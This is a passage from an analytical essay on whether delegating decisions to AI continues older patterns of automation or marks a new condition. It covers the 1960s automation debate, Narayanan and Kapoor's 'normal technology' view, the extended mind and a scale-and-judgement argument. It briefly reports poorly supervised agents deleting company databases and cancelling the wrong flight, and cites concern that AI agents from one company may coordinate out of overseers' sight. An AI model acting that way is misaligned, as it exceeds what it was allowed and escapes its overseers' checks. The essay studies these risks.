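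Samuel (1981) looked back on the dispute in comments on one of Wiener's older papers. He called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and his later preoccupation with automation almost paranoid, but he also listed areas where Wiener had been too cautious. In the early 1950s Wiener had denied that machines that could turn speech into writing, translate, or do a librarian's job were in sight. By 1981 information processing was the main use of computers. The automatic factory, which Wiener had expected much sooner, was still unfinished because engineers had underestimated how much factory work depends on vision.

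Burck also describes a warning more directly about delegation, which David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler gave in *Science*. They argued that people would give computers decisions they couldn't properly specify, such as the route of a new highway. The program would weigh the physical factors and ignore how ugly the road would be. Because it gave a neat answer without hesitating, people would be tempted to skip the value judgement and feel that they were no longer responsible. The psychologist Ulric Neisser added that a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, whereas a computer could handle only situations its programmer had anticipated.

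Burck found these warnings one-sided and based on supposition. He wrote that a company that abdicated to its computer would soon lose out to smarter competitors. That is a fair reply when bad decisions show up quickly in a company's results, but it is weaker when they take years to show or when competitors rely on similar machines and make the same mistakes.

### The Triple Revolution and the commission that disagreed

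The most explicit claim that machines had begun a new era came from people worried about jobs. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics, writers and activists, sent President Johnson a memorandum about revolutions in weaponry, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee declared that "a new era of production has begun", as different from the industrial era as that had been from the agricultural. It expected cybernation to bring "almost unlimited productive capacity" (quoted in Modern Age) while needing less and less human labour. Wages could then no longer be the main way of distributing income, so the committee asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. It predicted "unprecedented economic and social disorder" without such policies. The 34 signatories included the chemist Linus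 Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, and more than five hundred newspapers and magazines covered the document within about a year.

Another signatory, Robert Theobald (1964), wrote in *Cybernation and Human Rights* that nobody could consider the change "merely a continuation" of the previous 150 years. Harrington (1965) reported in *Statues of Daedalus* that output per man-hour in the private economy had grown by 2 per cent a year between 1909 and 1947, by 3.1 per cent between 1958 and 1963, and by 3.6 per cent between 1960 and 1963. Harrington also reported that ten men could make as many engine blocks in 1964 as 400 men had made ten years earlier.

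These numbers are weak evidence of a structural break. The early period includes the Depression. The two later periods last only five and three years, and each starts in a recession year, after which output per hour normally recovers fast. A fortyfold gain in one part of car-making is also little guide to an economy with many shops, schools and hospitals.

Critics made similar points at the time. In the exchange of letters involving Keyserling and the writer Donald Michael, the sociologist Daniel Bell disputed Michael's forecast of a "radical break" with the economic effects of earlier technology. An article in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries that accounted for almost half of civilian employment. The department saw no likelihood of computerisation in 16 of them over the coming decade, and in six more it expected computers only in the offices.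 Companies might use computers to control production in the remaining 14, but eight of those, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised.

Both sides agreed that unemployment was too high. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) calls the camps expansionists, who blamed weak demand, and structuralists, who blamed automation. Expansionists reasoned that if output per worker grows by 3 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.5 per cent, total output has to grow by about 4.5 per cent to keep unemployment from rising. When spending grows more slowly than that, people lose their jobs even if technology is advancing at its usual pace. In that case, a tax cut should help. Structuralists doubted that extra spending would reach a laid-off machinist in a town with no other factory. Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, initially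 stood between the two camps but moved towards the structuralists as factory jobs kept disappearing.

Congress responded by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included Reuther, Bell and the economist Robert Solow. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that technological change had sped up, but that no sharp break had occurred or was likely in the next decade. It found that output per man-hour had grown by about 2 per cent a year before the end of the war and about 3.2 per cent a year afterwards. Without agriculture, the later figure was about 2.5 per cent, so farming accounted for much of the acceleration. The commission expected machines to eliminate particular jobs without reducing the total amount of work, provided demand kept growing. Even so, it recommended a minimum income and public employment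 for people who couldn't find work, which was fairly close to what the committee had asked for.

Events over the next few years supported the commission's view. US unemployment averaged 5.2 per cent in 1964, 3.8 per cent in 1966 and 3.5 per cent in 1969. Employment rose from about 69 million to about 78 million over those five years, and output grew by roughly a quarter. A shortage of jobs was hardly the main cause of the disorder of the late 1960s. Productivity growth then slowed sharply in the 1970s, when a new era of production should have raised it. The expansionists could credit the 1964 tax cut for the job growth, but the Vietnam War also raised spending and took young men out of the labour market, so this wasn't a clean test of their theory.

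Wiener's economic forecasts had fared no better. He predicted in *The Human Use of Human Beings* an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. In a newspaper report reproduced by Afflictor, he said the new tools would take 10 or 20 years to come into their own. US manufacturing employment did not peak until 1979.

### Whether computers raise unique moral problems

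According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener began writing and lecturing about the ethics of computing soon after the Second World War. When philosophers turned the subject into a discipline in the 1980s, they argued about whether computers raise unique moral problems.

James Moor argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers were new because of what he called their logical malleability. People can make a computer do anything they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical operations that connect them, which makes it the nearest thing to a universal tool. Because computers let people do so many new things, they keep creating "policy vacuums", situations where people have no rules for what to do, or even lack clear concepts for writing them. Moor also worried that much of what a computer does is invisible. A program can involve so many calculations that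 nobody could inspect them all, even if its author understands every line. Wiener had made a similar point about the speed of machines.

Deborah Johnson took a more conservative position in her textbook *Computer Ethics*, describing the problems computers raise as new species of familiar moral issues, such as privacy, property and responsibility. On this view, the problems can still surprise people, but dealing with them doesn't require starting moral philosophy again.

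Walter Maner (1996), in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, thought this too modest. He considered an ethical problem unique to computing if computers are essential to it, if it exploits some property that only they have, and if it wouldn't have arisen without them. His test was to look for a satisfactory analogy that doesn't involve a computer. For example, copying a program isn't like stealing a bicycle, because the copier gets a perfect duplicate and the owner still has the original.

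Herman Tavani (2002), in *The Uniqueness Debate in Computer Ethics*, objected that this kind of argument conflates two claims. Computers may have unique features, and some moral problems may never have arisen without them, but it doesn't follow that the problems themselves are unique. He discussed a man who used the internet to stalk a young woman before killing her. The internet let him find out about her in ways that earlier stalkers couldn't, which matters a great deal to the police and to legislators, but the stalking was wrong for much the same reasons as it would have been in 1950. Tavani still saw value in computer ethics, since Moor's policy vacuums are worth studying whether or not they contain any new moral principles.

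Arguments about delegation have the same gap. Evidence that AI systems learn, act faster than any clerk, or answer questions on every subject describes the technology, but delegation changes in kind only if some safeguard has also stopped working. Maner's test is too easy to pass, because the lack of a good analogy may just mean that nobody has thought of one yet.

### The argument from past false alarms

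One could conclude from this history that people who announce a new era are usually wrong. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* already complained that the fear of technological unemployment kept returning despite every refutation. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* extends the complaint to AI. Wiener conceded that Butler's prophecy had not come true but said that machines were different now, and people who warn about AI today say the same about Wiener's prophecy. One reader replied that nobody in Wiener's day was close to building a human-level machine, "But we are now."

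How much the record should count depends on what the earlier machines were like. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to the hypothesis that any machine with a certain property will bring about a regime shift. An earlier machine then arrives with great publicity, and no shift follows. If there was a 90 per cent chance that this machine had the property, the hypothesis gave only a 10 per cent chance of nothing happening, and confidence in it should fall from 50 to about 9 per cent. If there was only a 10 per cent chance that the machine had the property, confidence should fall to about 47 per cent. Three independent failures of that weaker sort would bring it down to about 42 per cent. (These figures assume that without the property no shift would have occurred anyway.)

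Past failures count more heavily against the people announcing a new era than against the evidence for one. If experts announce a new era every twenty years regardless of what is happening, another announcement is very weak evidence by itself. That justifies starting with a low prior and ignoring the signatures on an open letter, but not ignoring a measurement or a demonstrated capability, which doesn't depend on anyone's record of predictions.

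Some of the forecasts also came true, though not always on time. Wiener reported his friends' estimate that a program would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and a note on an annotated copy of Wiener puts the actual wait at about 23 years. Samuel expected businessmen to be discussing problems with computers, almost as they did with other employees, in twenty years or so. That took nearly sixty years, so anyone who dismissed the idea in 1990 because the date had passed would have been wrong.

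However, this defence can explain away any failed prediction of a new era, because every machine has some property that earlier machines lacked. Wiener, for example, argued that Butler's machines had involved only power, whereas those of 1960 also involved some thinking and communication. The defence is worth something only if its proponents name the property in advance, explain why it should matter, and provide evidence that present machines have it.

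Wiener's arguments do rather well by this standard. He said in 1960 that the danger lay in machines that act too fast for people to intervene and that learn policies their makers can't follow. Automated trading had the speed by 2010, when a program sold futures into a falling market much as Wiener's factory made bottles. An automatic pause stopped the slide, so safeguards can still work on fast machines, though sometimes they must be machines themselves. The checkers program learned only by adjusting weights for a list of factors that people had given it. Developers of language models don't supply such a list. They train a large network on text and then have to investigate how it has learned to represent the text, often with limited success.

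Samuel's reply has held up less well, although it suited his own program. He was right that people still choose the training data, the objective and the instructions. If everything that results from those choices counts as "put in", it is still true that nothing else comes out. But in that sense the slogan gives no assurance that anyone can predict or correct what the machine does. That assurance came from his further claim that the programmer specifies the rules. He also expected people to build better mechanical brains only by understanding thought better, but developers have since greatly improved language models by using more data and computing power, without a matching advance in understanding how the models work.

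The Triple Revolution's prediction that automation would make labour in general unnecessary depended on a different property. Machines would also have to be able to do the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. A machine that bored engine blocks couldn't do that. Language models can attempt a much wider range of office work, though not most physical work, and whether employment has actually changed has to be checked against recent data. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* quotes the economist Larry Summers, who recalled learning in the 1970s that smart people like Solow dismissed technological unemployment and stupid people believed in it. Years later, he thought the world looked a good deal as it would if the stupid people had been right.

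Neisser's objection that a computer can deal only with situations its programmer anticipated also fits today's systems poorly. A language model can produce a sensible travel itinerary for a particular grandmother, budget and village that nobody at an AI company anticipated. That removes one old reason for refusing to delegate openly to a machine. It also makes Johnson and Kobler's worry more pressing, because the highway department can now ask for an opinion about ugliness too and will get a neat answer.

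## The case that AI delegation continues the old pattern

Supporters of the continuity view can grant that machines now learn, answer questions and accept open requests, and still doubt that this changes delegation as much as it seems to. A highway department, for example, can get a language model's opinion of a route in a minute, but it still has to hold hearings, buy the land and build the road, and an official has to answer for the result. The four main arguments for continuity concern how slowly organisations absorb a technology, where human work goes when machines take over part of it, how much thinking has always happened outside people's heads, and what sort of thing a language model is. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

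### Organisations set the pace

The best-known version of the continuity view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor or harmless. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they added "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is an exception among powerful technologies.

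Narayanan and Kapoor start from older research on how inventions spread, which separates an invention from the products people make with it and from the adoption of those products. They divide the process for AI into four stages. First, researchers improve what a model can do. Companies then build products on it, such as coding agents, which write and run software. Next, individuals try the products and find out what they are good for. Finally, organisations, professions and laws change to fit the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limits and that the last takes decades.

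The main precedent for this view is the electrification of factories. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) explained that a single large steam engine once drove a whole factory through belts and gears. Owners first tried to replace the engine with electric power and change nothing else, which didn't work. It took them about 40 years to realise that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, so they could lay out the building around an assembly line. This also required new labour laws and different ways of training and hiring people. Narayanan thinks companies that sell AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers are repeating the owners' first mistake. He also points out that nobody relied on the electric utilities to redesign the factories.

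Prospect magazine mentions two of the obstacles to AI that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Hospitals have tried systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, but these often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer than their developers expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. Some delays have nothing to do with the technology. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although its drawbacks are obvious.

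If this is right, the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than people think. A model affects society only when somebody deploys it, and managers, regulators, insurers and users can then slow its adoption or change how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 came round to their view, because they had never predicted that models would stop improving. They say an impressive new model shouldn't count against their view either.

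Narayanan and Kapoor also have some evidence that social change does not reliably follow technical change. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI up to 2026. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor found his technical predictions from 2021 "eerily accurate" but say that his social ones mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded. This evidence comes from only one forecaster, though he understood the technology unusually well.

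A slow change can still have unfamiliar results, which weakens the argument from slow adoption. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, but reveals little about what they are adopting or what life will be like in fifty years. As in the ecologists' lakes, a slow build-up can lead to a threshold shift. It can also lead to a change in kind, if a safeguard stops working once enough people have stopped doing the work it relied on.

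Narayanan and Kapoor don't really dispute this. They say they don't know what comes after the period they describe, and that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. So their argument is mainly about how much time people have to respond. If a law firm takes twenty years to reorganise, regulators can watch the first five years and amend the rules. Their argument counts against an abrupt structural break in AI's economic effects, but it doesn't settle whether the world will be familiar at the end of those twenty years.

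### Where the human work goes

The second argument is about who does what after a machine takes over part of a job. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, test it on software because coding agents are unusually capable, programmers adopted them fast, and few regulations limited their use. If AI were going to replace the people in a profession, software engineers should be among the first.

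Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. For a program that schedules a hospital's operating theatres, deciding means finding out what the surgeons need, which rules apply, and whether emergencies can displace planned operations. Executing means designing the program and writing the code. Delivering means testing it, connecting it to the hospital's other systems, maintaining it, and taking responsibility for errors such as double bookings. Engineers move back and forth between these kinds of work during a project. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI has greatly shortened execution, but that deciding and delivering still take people about as long as before. Both require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings, which takes engineers time to develop.

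If writing code takes up a share *s* of a team's time and AI reduces that to zero, while everything else takes as long as before, the team can finish 1/(1 − *s*) times as many projects. In his keynote, Narayanan put execution at perhaps a third of the work, which gives a factor of 1.5. A 2019 paper that he and Kapoor cite found that estimates of the time developers spend coding ranged from 9 to 61 per cent, which gives factors from about 1.1 to 2.6. Even instant, flawless coding would therefore not make a typical team ten times as productive. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases. The number of releases is a crude measure because it doesn't measure how useful each one is, but the result fits this model better than the idea that code was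 the bottleneck.

They expect the engineer's job to become more like that of a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. Calculating machines had a similar effect on the staff of the *Nautical Almanac*. The change also continues a trend within software. More than twenty years ago, US labour statisticians began counting programmers, who mostly write code, separately from software engineers, who also decide what to build and deliver it. The number of programmers has been shrinking, and they earn much less than software engineers.

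Much of the argument depends on a distinction between two ways of using a coding agent. In vibe coding, users describe what they want, don't read the code and notice only visible faults. In agentic engineering, users supervise the agent and remain responsible for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor mention SWE-chat, a collection of logs from open-source developers, in which developers kept only 44 per cent of the agents' code in the versions they saved. Vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes by humans alone. The developers had volunteered their logs, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

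#### Capability and reliability

Narayanan's keynote offers a further reason why people still have to check the work. AI developers usually report accuracy, the share of tasks an AI agent gets right, but two equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose two agents process invoices with 70 per cent accuracy. One always gets the same 70 out of 100 kinds of invoice right, while the other has a 30 per cent chance of failing on any invoice. A company can give the first agent those 70 kinds and leave the rest to its staff. With the second, somebody has to check every invoice, and a batch of five will be entirely right only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). None of the agent benchmarks Narayanan's team looked at distinguished between the two cases.

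His team therefore measured reliability separately, using 10 to 12 metrics in four groups. The two invoice agents differ in the first, consistency. Robustness is whether an agent copes with small changes in its environment, and calibration is whether it can tell afterwards if it got the task right. Operational safety is whether people can recover from the agent's failures, which is easy with a misspelt file name but may not be with a deleted database. The team tested models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose sharply over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

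Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have at most two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without a person. For example, a conventional program that controls an aircraft is not general-purpose, and an agent that is general-purpose can help a doctor but not with full automation. He thinks this is why AI has so far mostly worked alongside people. The result covers only two benchmarks and one way of measuring reliability, and he hopes agents will overcome this limit. It explains why hospitals and banks still need people to check an agent's work, but it doesn't show that they always will.

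#### When the remaining work is automated too

Narayanan lists occupations that survived earlier predictions that they would disappear. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown, and they use AI enthusiastically. Machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

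The number of bank tellers in the United States later fell, once customers could bank on their phones. Workers can move to other tasks only as long as people still do some of the work. If AI systems also become better at working out what customers want and at testing the finished program, it is unclear where the engineer would move next. Chess is a small example. Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer from 1998, and for years such teams beat the strongest programs, but according to oliviahelens, the human had become useless by around 2013.

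Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once people can delegate a decision to AI, all their competitors can too, so delegating it gives no advantage and human judgement moves up to harder decisions. Software keeps getting more complex, and they see no limit to this. Growing complexity guarantees that there will always be harder decisions, but the argument also requires people to remain better than machines at making them. Narayanan expects that they will, arguing that AI is much stronger at tasks with a checkable answer, such as making a program run faster, than at tasks without one, such as deciding whether the program was worth building. He presents his more detailed ideas about why AI lags in creativity as hypotheses that need testing.

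Narayanan and Kapoor's other answer is that societies can use law, liability and professional norms to hold a person accountable whatever machines can do, just as a court may require a lawyer's signature whoever drafted the brief. This is a sound reply to the claim that human control is doomed, but it is partly a proposal, as they acknowledge when they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". A required signature can also become a formality, as the Ming emperors' approval of their secretaries' drafts may often have done.

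So it matters whether people who keep formal control also use it. Stories about badly supervised agents deleting company databases have spread widely, and Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such cases make the news because they are unusual. They may be right, but news reports can't establish how common poor supervision is. They also call information about poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in the data. Narayanan told his audience that he has to resist the temptation to treat agents as black boxes. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working, and tries to master a task himself before he uses AI for it, because otherwise he loses what little skill he has.

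### Thinking outside the head

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a more radical claim about tools in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

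Clark and Chalmers argue that something outside the head counts as part of a person's thinking if it plays a role we would readily call thinking inside the head. This doesn't make every library book part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition is necessary.

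If they are right, a person who hands a task to a tool is not losing a piece of a complete mind. Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems that draw on non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see AI's threats and promise.

Appiah reaches a similar conclusion without the claim about what beliefs are made of. In many couples, one person remembers birthdays and the other remembers where the passports are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that he could talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because other speakers can tell them apart. Andrew Wiles relied on results he hadn't re-derived when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Appiah concludes that knowing something now largely means being able to find, interpret and combine what other people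 know. On this account, a language model is a new addition to an already very large network of people and instruments.

This affects how Appiah judges deskilling, which he thinks covers very different kinds of loss. In the nineteenth century, a middle-class family that wanted to hear a Brahms symphony at home usually had to play it themselves, in a four-hand piano arrangement. The gramophone let the next generation hear far more music, but they knew each piece less intimately. Workers at a Boston bakery judged the bread by smell and sight in the 1970s, while their successors in the 1990s chose it from a screen. The bread was still good, but these later workers knew they weren't really bakers. For most purposes, Appiah would compare people who use AI with people who don't, instead of asking what an individual can still do alone. Doctors who get worse at spotting polyps unaided may still miss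 fewer cancers with AI's help.

Appiah considers most deskilling benign in the long run, with two exceptions. He calls deskilling erosive when people lose basic abilities and get nothing in return, like a pilot who freezes when the autopilot fails. He calls it constitutive when people lose capacities that make them human, such as judgement, imagination and empathy. In the constitutive kind, people might start to frame their questions to suit the system and choose from the replies it offers, and their conversation would gradually become shallower without any spectacular failure.

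A chatbot, however, can give Otto answers that he never wrote in his notebook. If he asks whether he should sell his flat and move in with his daughter, it returns a recommendation, with reasons he may never have considered. He hasn't endorsed this answer in the past, so on the strictest version of the 1998 account it is somebody else's advice, or something very like it, and not yet his belief.

Clark and Chalmers could have answered this objection, since they saw no reason in principle why one person's mind couldn't extend into another's. People have always thought with the help of spouses and trusted secretaries, who form views of their own. But if the chatbot resembles a secretary more than a notebook, Otto needs the safeguards that go with advisers, such as a second opinion. The condition of automatic trust makes this harder, because the less Otto questions the chatbot, the better it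 qualifies as part of his mind and the less likely he is to notice when it is wrong. The extended-mind argument gives good grounds for thinking that reliance on outside help is old and natural, but it doesn't show that relying on a chatbot is safe. If Otto's tools really are part of his mind, a company that alters or withdraws one of them can do him more harm than an ordinary supplier could.

### Language models as social institutions

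The fourth argument is that language models should be thought of as cultural and social technologies rather than mainly as intelligent agents. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares them to writing and print, which give people access to what others have recorded, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise that information.

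A baker who buys flour doesn't need to know about a drought, the cost of diesel or a rival buyer abroad, because the market price sums up their effects in one number. The price is useful because it leaves out nearly all the detail, and nobody could work back from it to the drought. An election result similarly summarizes millions of opinions. On this view, a language model is a summary of an enormous body of text that people can use to produce new text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

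Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, connect this to the work of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations. Simon held that people can't process enough information about a complicated world, so they build institutions that simplify it. Villagers can rely on gossip to learn who is honest, but a country of millions needs censuses, prices and official categories. Farrell and Shalizi see AI as the latest such simplification in a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. They add that people have long spoken of markets and states as though these had intentions, and now speak of chatbots the same way.

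The comparison also helps predict mistakes. A benefits office designs its forms for common cases, so a claimant with an unusual family arrangement may find no box to tick. Developers likewise train language models to do well on average, so the models are least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in the training text. Farrell and Shalizi warn that a model may give no sign that it has reached such a case. Simplifications can also mislead the people in charge. Farrell and colleagues argue that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability that led to the 2008 crisis was building.

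An obvious difficulty with comparing AI to a library is that AI agents can act on a person's behalf and libraries can't. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that existing systems were very far from the human ability to act on a changing world and set new goals, and that making the models larger wouldn't change this. They allowed that an artificial system might manage it one day. Developers have since built AI agents, often around a language model, that search, write files, spend money and cause damage. Describing the model as a summary of human culture does little to help a passenger when such an agent cancels the wrong flight.

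Their comparison with markets and bureaucracies gives them a better answer than the comparison with libraries, because a tax office also acts. It sends letters, freezes accounts and seizes cars without being a single mind with wishes of its own. People who deal with it need appeals, audits and published rules, and theories about its inner life are of little use to them. The lesson about safeguards therefore doesn't depend on the claim that language models aren't agents. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on that claim either. They say their view covers everything people call AI, and Narayanan bases much of his case on coding agents.

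Still, the comparison with print and markets is not very reassuring. Farrell and colleagues themselves say that earlier technologies of this kind transformed whole societies, for good and ill. Print helped to bring about the French Revolution. It took long political effort to add editors, peer review and libel law to print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators to markets. If a regime shift means that the old safeguards no longer suffice, then some of AI's predecessors probably caused one, and the pattern that AI might be continuing includes regime shifts. Farrell and Shalizi come close to saying this when they joke that the Singularity, the moment when technology is supposed to transform human life beyond recognition, began with the Industrial Revolution.

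### What would count against the view

In his keynote, Narayanan says that his framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. This makes the view testable, but recursive self-improvement may not be a clear test. In their 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had said that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main obstacles to using AI lie outside the technology.

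The two statements are consistent if a change counts as a discontinuity only when it shows up in AI's effects on the world. Narayanan notes that a company could claim self-improvement because its model proposes small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which he regards as a glorified version of an old technique. It could also make the claim because it had replaced the creativity of the entire worldwide community of AI researchers, hundreds of thousands of people. He also denies that self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy or superintelligence implies any of the others. An excellent cancer drug designed by an AI system would still have to go through clinical trials, which often require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

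An announcement from a laboratory would therefore not refute him. His view would be weakened if hospitals, law firms and ministries reorganised themselves around AI within two or three years, or if companies that took people out of both deciding and delivering in high-stakes work outperformed their competitors. Evidence about how much AI research AI systems already do is relevant to the first step towards self-improvement, and adoption figures are relevant to the rest. Rapid change could refute his timetable soon, but confirming it would take decades. He and Kapoor accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

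Narayanan and Kapoor have also made two narrower predictions that people can check sooner. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams with simple software, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. oliviahelens thinks both predictions are already failing, and cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match the best human forecasters by about mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the forecasting prediction, which is only that AI won't do meaningfully better, and winning a debate is different from persuading someone to act against their own interests. If AI clearly and repeatedly beat well-equipped human teams, that would refute the forecasting prediction and weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that there are few real-world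 mental tasks, unlike chess, in which AI can far outperform people.

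## The case that scale and intelligence together create a new condition

The continuity arguments mostly compare AI with one predecessor at a time, such as a notebook, a secretary or a tax office. Supporters of the regime-shift view can accept that a chatbot resembles each of these in some respect and still object that no predecessor had every relevant feature at once. Print and calculators reached millions of people without exercising judgement, while doctors and secretaries exercised judgement for only a few people each. An AI system can exercise judgement for millions, and this combination may remove protections that people relied on without much thought.

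The argument has five premises:

1. Millions of people can safely rely on the same tool if it is narrow and predictable.
2. People can safely rely on delegates who use judgement if those delegates are many, differ from one another, have to answer for their work and can refuse to do it.
3. An AI system that uses judgement on a wide range of tasks is neither narrow nor predictable.
4. Copies of one AI system are not many different delegates. They don't answer for their work as people do, and they can't refuse independently of one another.
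5. Nothing else yet does the job of these safeguards.

"Judgement" here means choosing steps or answers that nobody specified in advance, as in open delegation. "Scale" means the number of people who rely on copies of the same delegate. If all five premises are true, delegation to AI is a change in kind, because safeguards that used to work no longer apply. This would be so even if AI systems were no cleverer than people, had no goals of their own, and caused no break in any trend line.

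| | Each delegate serves few people | Copies of one delegate serve very many people |
|---|---|---|
| Little judgement | Tally stick, door-closer: narrow and predictable, and errors stay local | Printed table, calculator: errors spread, but they repeat exactly and one correction can serve everyone |
| Wide judgement | Doctor, lawyer, secretary: many, different, answerable, able to refuse | Language model, AI agent: possibly neither set of safeguards |

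Recommender systems and trading programs, the borderline cases among earlier machines, fall between the two cells on the right. Machines therefore moved towards the bottom right cell over decades, which is some evidence for the continuity view.

### What made tools and people safe enough

A misprint in a table of logarithms could cause a navigator to miscalculate his position, but it didn't affect his decisions about the rest of his life. The error was also the same every time, so anyone who found it could warn everyone else. A navigator today may consult a language model about his position, his finances and his marriage, and nobody can work out from its design where it will go wrong. The philosopher Philipp Koralus explained part of the reason in a keynote for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*. Researchers once expected to build AI from a theory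 of valid inference, and later from the mathematics of probability, but today's systems are based on neither.

Users can restore some of the lost narrowness by restricting what a system does. If a bank uses a language model only to sort letters into five trays, it can measure how often the model picks the wrong tray, much as it would test any other machine. So the third premise depends on how people use general-purpose systems, and a more cautious user can make it false.

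The historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument is mainly about AI's ability to exercise judgement. At Davos, in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he argued that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent." The owner of an ordinary knife decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it, he said in remarks that The Christian Post reported, while AI is a knife that can decide for itself. This distinguishes AI from a knife but not from a cook, and people have hired cooks for thousands of years. But no cook has ever worked for a hundred million households at once, as a single AI system could.

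A cook, or any other human delegate, usually knows more about the work than the delegator and may not share her interests. Economists call the difficulties that result principal-agent problems, and the usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. An estate agent on commission has a reason to get a good price, his client can ask what he has been doing, and a court can make him pay if he cheats her. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws on this economics and on the law of agency. He doubts that the usual remedies will work well on AI agents, which can make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human delegate could match.

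One of Kolt's examples is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it should ask for permission, whether it may pass work to other agents and who pays for any harm. Human employees get vague instructions too, but they can usually guess some of the limits and have their own reasons to respect them. Kolt still thinks the concepts of agency law are a good guide to what can go wrong, but recommends new technical and legal arrangements, including liability, to make up for the old remedies that fail.

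Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied the point about refusal to dictatorships in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He argues that an autocrat with capable enough AI systems would not face those limits. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

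A general who wants to clear a square by force needs hundreds of soldiers to obey, and each of them can refuse. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. But a company makes that decision once for all copies of a model, so whoever controls the model can also reverse it for all of them at once. Still, a refusal built into every copy could protect people better than soldiers' consciences, which have often failed.

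Amodei also doubts that people can keep AI systems in check by setting them against one another. He argues that humans vary enormously, whereas the AI systems in use may all derive from a very small number of base models, and AI companies use broadly similar training methods that may fail in the same way everywhere. thezvi adds that people balance one another's power partly because each can be in only one place at a time and has trouble coordinating with the rest. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note that models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat the artificial agents as independent, even though agents that belong to one company may coordinate.

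### One adviser for a thousand decisions

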